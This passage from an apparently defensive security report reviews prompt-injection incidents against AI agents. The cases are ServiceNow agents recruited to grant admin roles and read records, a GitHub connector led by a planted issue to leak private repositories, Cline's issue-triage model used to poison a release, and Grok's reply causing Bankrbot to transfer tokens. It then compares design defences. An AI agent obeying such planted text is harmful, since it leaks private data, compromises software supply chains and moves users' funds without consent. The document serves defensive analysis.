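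By default, the agents act with the rights of the person who started the task, in this case an administrator. Three other defaults helped the attack: the underlying models support handing work to other agents, agents deployed in the same place join the same team, and every agent on a team can find the others. ServiceNow's own protection against prompt attacks was on throughout. In other tests, AppOmni got one agent to give the attacker an administrator's role and another to email out the contents of records.

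ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. That leaves each customer to fix the problem. AppOmni recommends putting agents with different duties on separate teams and requiring a person to approve each use of a powerful tool. Separating the agents is more dependable, since people miss many dangerous requests when they approve actions all day.

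In 2026, outsiders without an account could similarly attack agents through public web forms. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes two such flaws, one in Salesforce's Agentforce and one in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. In both, text submitted through a form could make an agent email customer data to an attacker. Microsoft's entry for the Copilot Studio flaw in the public catalogue, MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), confirms that an attacker needed no login. Both companies have patched their products.

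### The GitHub connector: from a public issue to private code

GitHub hosts software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. GitHub's official connector lets an agent work with a user's repositories through the Model Context Protocol.

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, May 2025) demonstrated an attack on a test account with public and private repositories. The user asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at open issues in a public repository. An instruction planted in one issue led the agent to read the user's private repositories and put what it found into a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could view on the public repository. The leaked details included the account holder's salary and plans to move abroad.

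Each tool worked as designed, and the connector had no bug that GitHub could patch. The agent had access to both public and private repositories in the same session. The Claude desktop application asks for approval of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs note that many users permanently allow a tool.

They recommend giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs, and they publish a rule that limits each session to the first repository it accesses. Code enforces the rule without having to recognise the attack. The rule would also block legitimate tasks that span two repositories. It applies only to a list of named actions, so it wouldn't cover a repository tool missing from that list. A rule that denied actions by default would avoid that problem.

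### Cline: from an issue title to a software release

In December 2025, the developers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, began using Claude to automatically sort incoming GitHub issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger this process, and Claude could run shell commands. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account of what followed.

On GitHub, the step could only read the code and write to issues. But it shared a build cache, a store of files kept to speed up later runs, with the process that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who got the model to run a command could plant files in the cache. The nightly process, which held the passwords for publishing Cline, would then load those files. Khan points out in *Clinejection* that the nightly passwords were as powerful as those for the main releases.

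Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. The company didn't act on his report until he published it on 9 February, and then removed the vulnerable step within 30 minutes. It also tried to replace the exposed passwords but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes the command-line version of Cline. The company then checked a management page, which showed no active tokens even though the exposed one was still active.

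On 17 February, somebody used the token to publish an altered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate agent program. The altered version remained available for about eight hours. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have reached the token, but he doesn't identify the person or show the issue used in the attack, so the role of the prompt attack is a well-supported inference.

The harm is hard to estimate. Rizwan calls it low and reports that the rest of the package was identical to the previous release. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a researcher at another firm, Endor Labs, who agrees, partly because the installation didn't start OpenClaw's background service. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a blog's estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of developer machines affected may be lower, because automated build systems download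 packages too. Still, nobody who installed Cline that morning had agreed to run OpenClaw, which accounted for most of the approval flaws in Santos-Grueiro's collection of advisories.

Cline's developers removed the sorting step and stopped using the cache in any process that handles publishing passwords. They no longer keep a long-lived npm token. When they replace a password, they now test that the old one no longer works.

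### Grok and Bankrbot: a reply treated as an order

Grok is xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Bankrbot is a trading agent that carries out instructions posted there. Bankr gives a cryptocurrency wallet to every X account that interacts with it, and Grok's account had one.

On 4 May 2026, a user posted a message to Grok in Morse code. According to the reconstruction in CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Grok decoded it into a plain public reply that addressed Bankrbot and asked it to send tokens. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent three billion tokens to the attacker. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts their value at $150,000 to $200,000.

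BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker first widened the wallet's permissions by sending it a membership token, which unlocked Bankrbot's full transfer functions. A stranger could therefore expand what the agent was allowed to do. In the same article, the Bankr team explain that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet. The attacker never controlled Grok's account, but he only had to get Grok to produce one sentence.

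Bankr's founder confirmed, according to the security firm Zealynx, that an earlier version had blocked transfers triggered by Grok's replies and that the team had removed this block before launch. Restoring the block would protect only against Grok, not against other bots that repeat what strangers write. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the recipient reportedly sold the tokens soon afterwards, and linked funds were later returned or converted.

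Anyone can check the transfer on a public ledger. The conversation that led to it is less certain, because the key post has disappeared and most accounts rely on what others saw on X.

### Which designs would have stopped each attack

| Case | Path of the untrusted text | Permission that mattered | Result | Design that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email → Copilot's answer → browser | Reading everything the employee can read | Demonstration | Confidentiality labels that cover image loading |
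| ServiceNow | Ticket → sorting agent → records agent | An administrator's rights | Demonstration | Conflux's check on everyone who influenced the action |
| GitHub connector | Public issue → agent → public pull request | Access to public and private repositories together | Demonstration | Confidentiality labels on private repositories |
| Cline | Issue title → sorting model → cache → release | Shell commands and a shared cache | Unwanted software installed | Action-selector with no shell |
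| Grok and Bankrbot | Post → Grok's reply → Bankrbot | Moving tokens from the wallet | Tokens transferred | Conflux's check, with the post's author on record |

These verdicts come from the designs as described, not from rerunning the attacks, and each depends on a condition.

FIDES would block the image request in EchoLeak if the developer applied its check there, because it would treat the attacker who owns the image's site as a recipient who isn't allowed to read the internal documents. But the browser loads the image after the model has finished, outside the usual loop of tool calls, so the data would still leave if the developer checked only tool calls, even with correct labels. The dual LLM pattern wouldn't be enough by itself either, because a quarantined model that received the email and the documents together could write the same image address.

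Labels suit the GitHub case better, because the leak went through an ordinary tool call. Anyone can read a public pull request, but only the account's owner can read the private repositories. The one-repository rule would also have worked, with much less effort.

In the ServiceNow case, the author of the planted text did not have permission to open the confidential ticket, so Conflux would refuse the read if the developer has it check reads. If it checked only changes, the attack might succeed, because its last step was an edit to the attacker's own ticket.

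A model that could only pick a category from a fixed list would have done most of Cline's issue sorting, and a malicious title could only have got its issue filed in the wrong place. Checking each tool call would have helped less, unless the rules banned the shell, because the attack spread through a cache that didn't appear in any tool call's arguments. Labels that stay with stored data could also have helped, by marking files as untrusted if they were written after the model read a stranger's text. The release process could then have refused to load them.

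Bankrbot correctly identified the account that posted the order but had no record of who originally wrote the words. If the Morse message's author had been recorded, Conflux would have checked whether he was allowed to move tokens from Grok's wallet, which he was not. Patterns that start from a trusted user's request, such as plan-then-execute, help little here because no trusted user had asked for anything.

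### What operators publish about their defences

Ravia lists Copilot's four controls from an attacker's point of view and shows that one email could get past all of them in early 2025. Only Microsoft could count how many earlier attacks the classifier had stopped. Ravia also repeats Microsoft's statement that no customers were affected, without saying how the company checked.

Anthropic publishes more figures, including the false-block and miss rates for Claude Code's automatic approval. Both rates are self-reported and cover decisions on actions Anthropic already had on record, so they don't measure how many prompt attacks its customers encounter or how many succeed. OpenAI's change to how Codex attributes summaries is a design decision with no accompanying rate. The attack success rate for OpenAI's automatic reviewer comes from a test commissioned by Anthropic, its competitor.

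Cline's post-mortem is the most useful account from an operator in the five cases. Rizwan admits that Cline ignored the report and botched the token replacement, and he describes an audit of every release over the eight weeks of exposure. The package was public, so outsiders could check the claim about its contents, but they have to take his word that nobody accessed user data. He doesn't say how many people installed the altered version.

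Aim Security, AppOmni and Invariant Labs also have a commercial interest, since all three sell protection against the attacks they describe. AppOmni (2025) announced its monitoring product for ServiceNow agents in November of the year it did this research. That doesn't make the findings wrong, and Microsoft's fix supports Aim's. But none of the three gives the number of attempts behind its demonstration, so readers can't tell whether an attack works once in 200 tries or every time. Invariant Labs also writes that many ready-made detectors miss its attack, but it doesn't name the detectors or give a count.

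### Why the cases give no attack rate

People know about these cases because someone looked for a flaw and published it, or because the damage was visible, so the number of published cases follows the amount of research. In July 2026, Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. This is strong evidence that such flaws are easy to find, but almost no evidence of how often anyone exploits them. By June 2025, Willison had already counted about a dozen products with leaks like EchoLeak (*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, 2025).

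The two cases with real effects both left public traces, one in a software registry and one on a public ledger. An attack like EchoLeak would show the employee a normal-looking answer, or at most a broken image, with no mention of the email that carried the attack. If criminals had used it quietly, there might be no report. The absence of known victims is therefore weaker evidence against data theft than against theft of money.

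In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. This suggests criminal interest, but doesn't show how many victims there have been.

Incident databases depend on their sources and can misrepresent cases. The OECD's monitor collects cases automatically from news reports, so it includes only what journalists cover. Its summaries are AI-generated, and its headlines can overstate a case. For example, the title of its entry on the web-form flaws, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), suggests real leaks, but the text describes vulnerabilities that the security firm Capsule Security discovered. A count based on titles would therefore include two leaks. The AI Incident Database's entry on Grok relies on two articles, one from a company's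 blog.

Estimating how often attacks occur would require taking a random sample of deployed applications' inputs, including those no detector flagged, and checking it for planted instructions. Only the operators have logs of these inputs.
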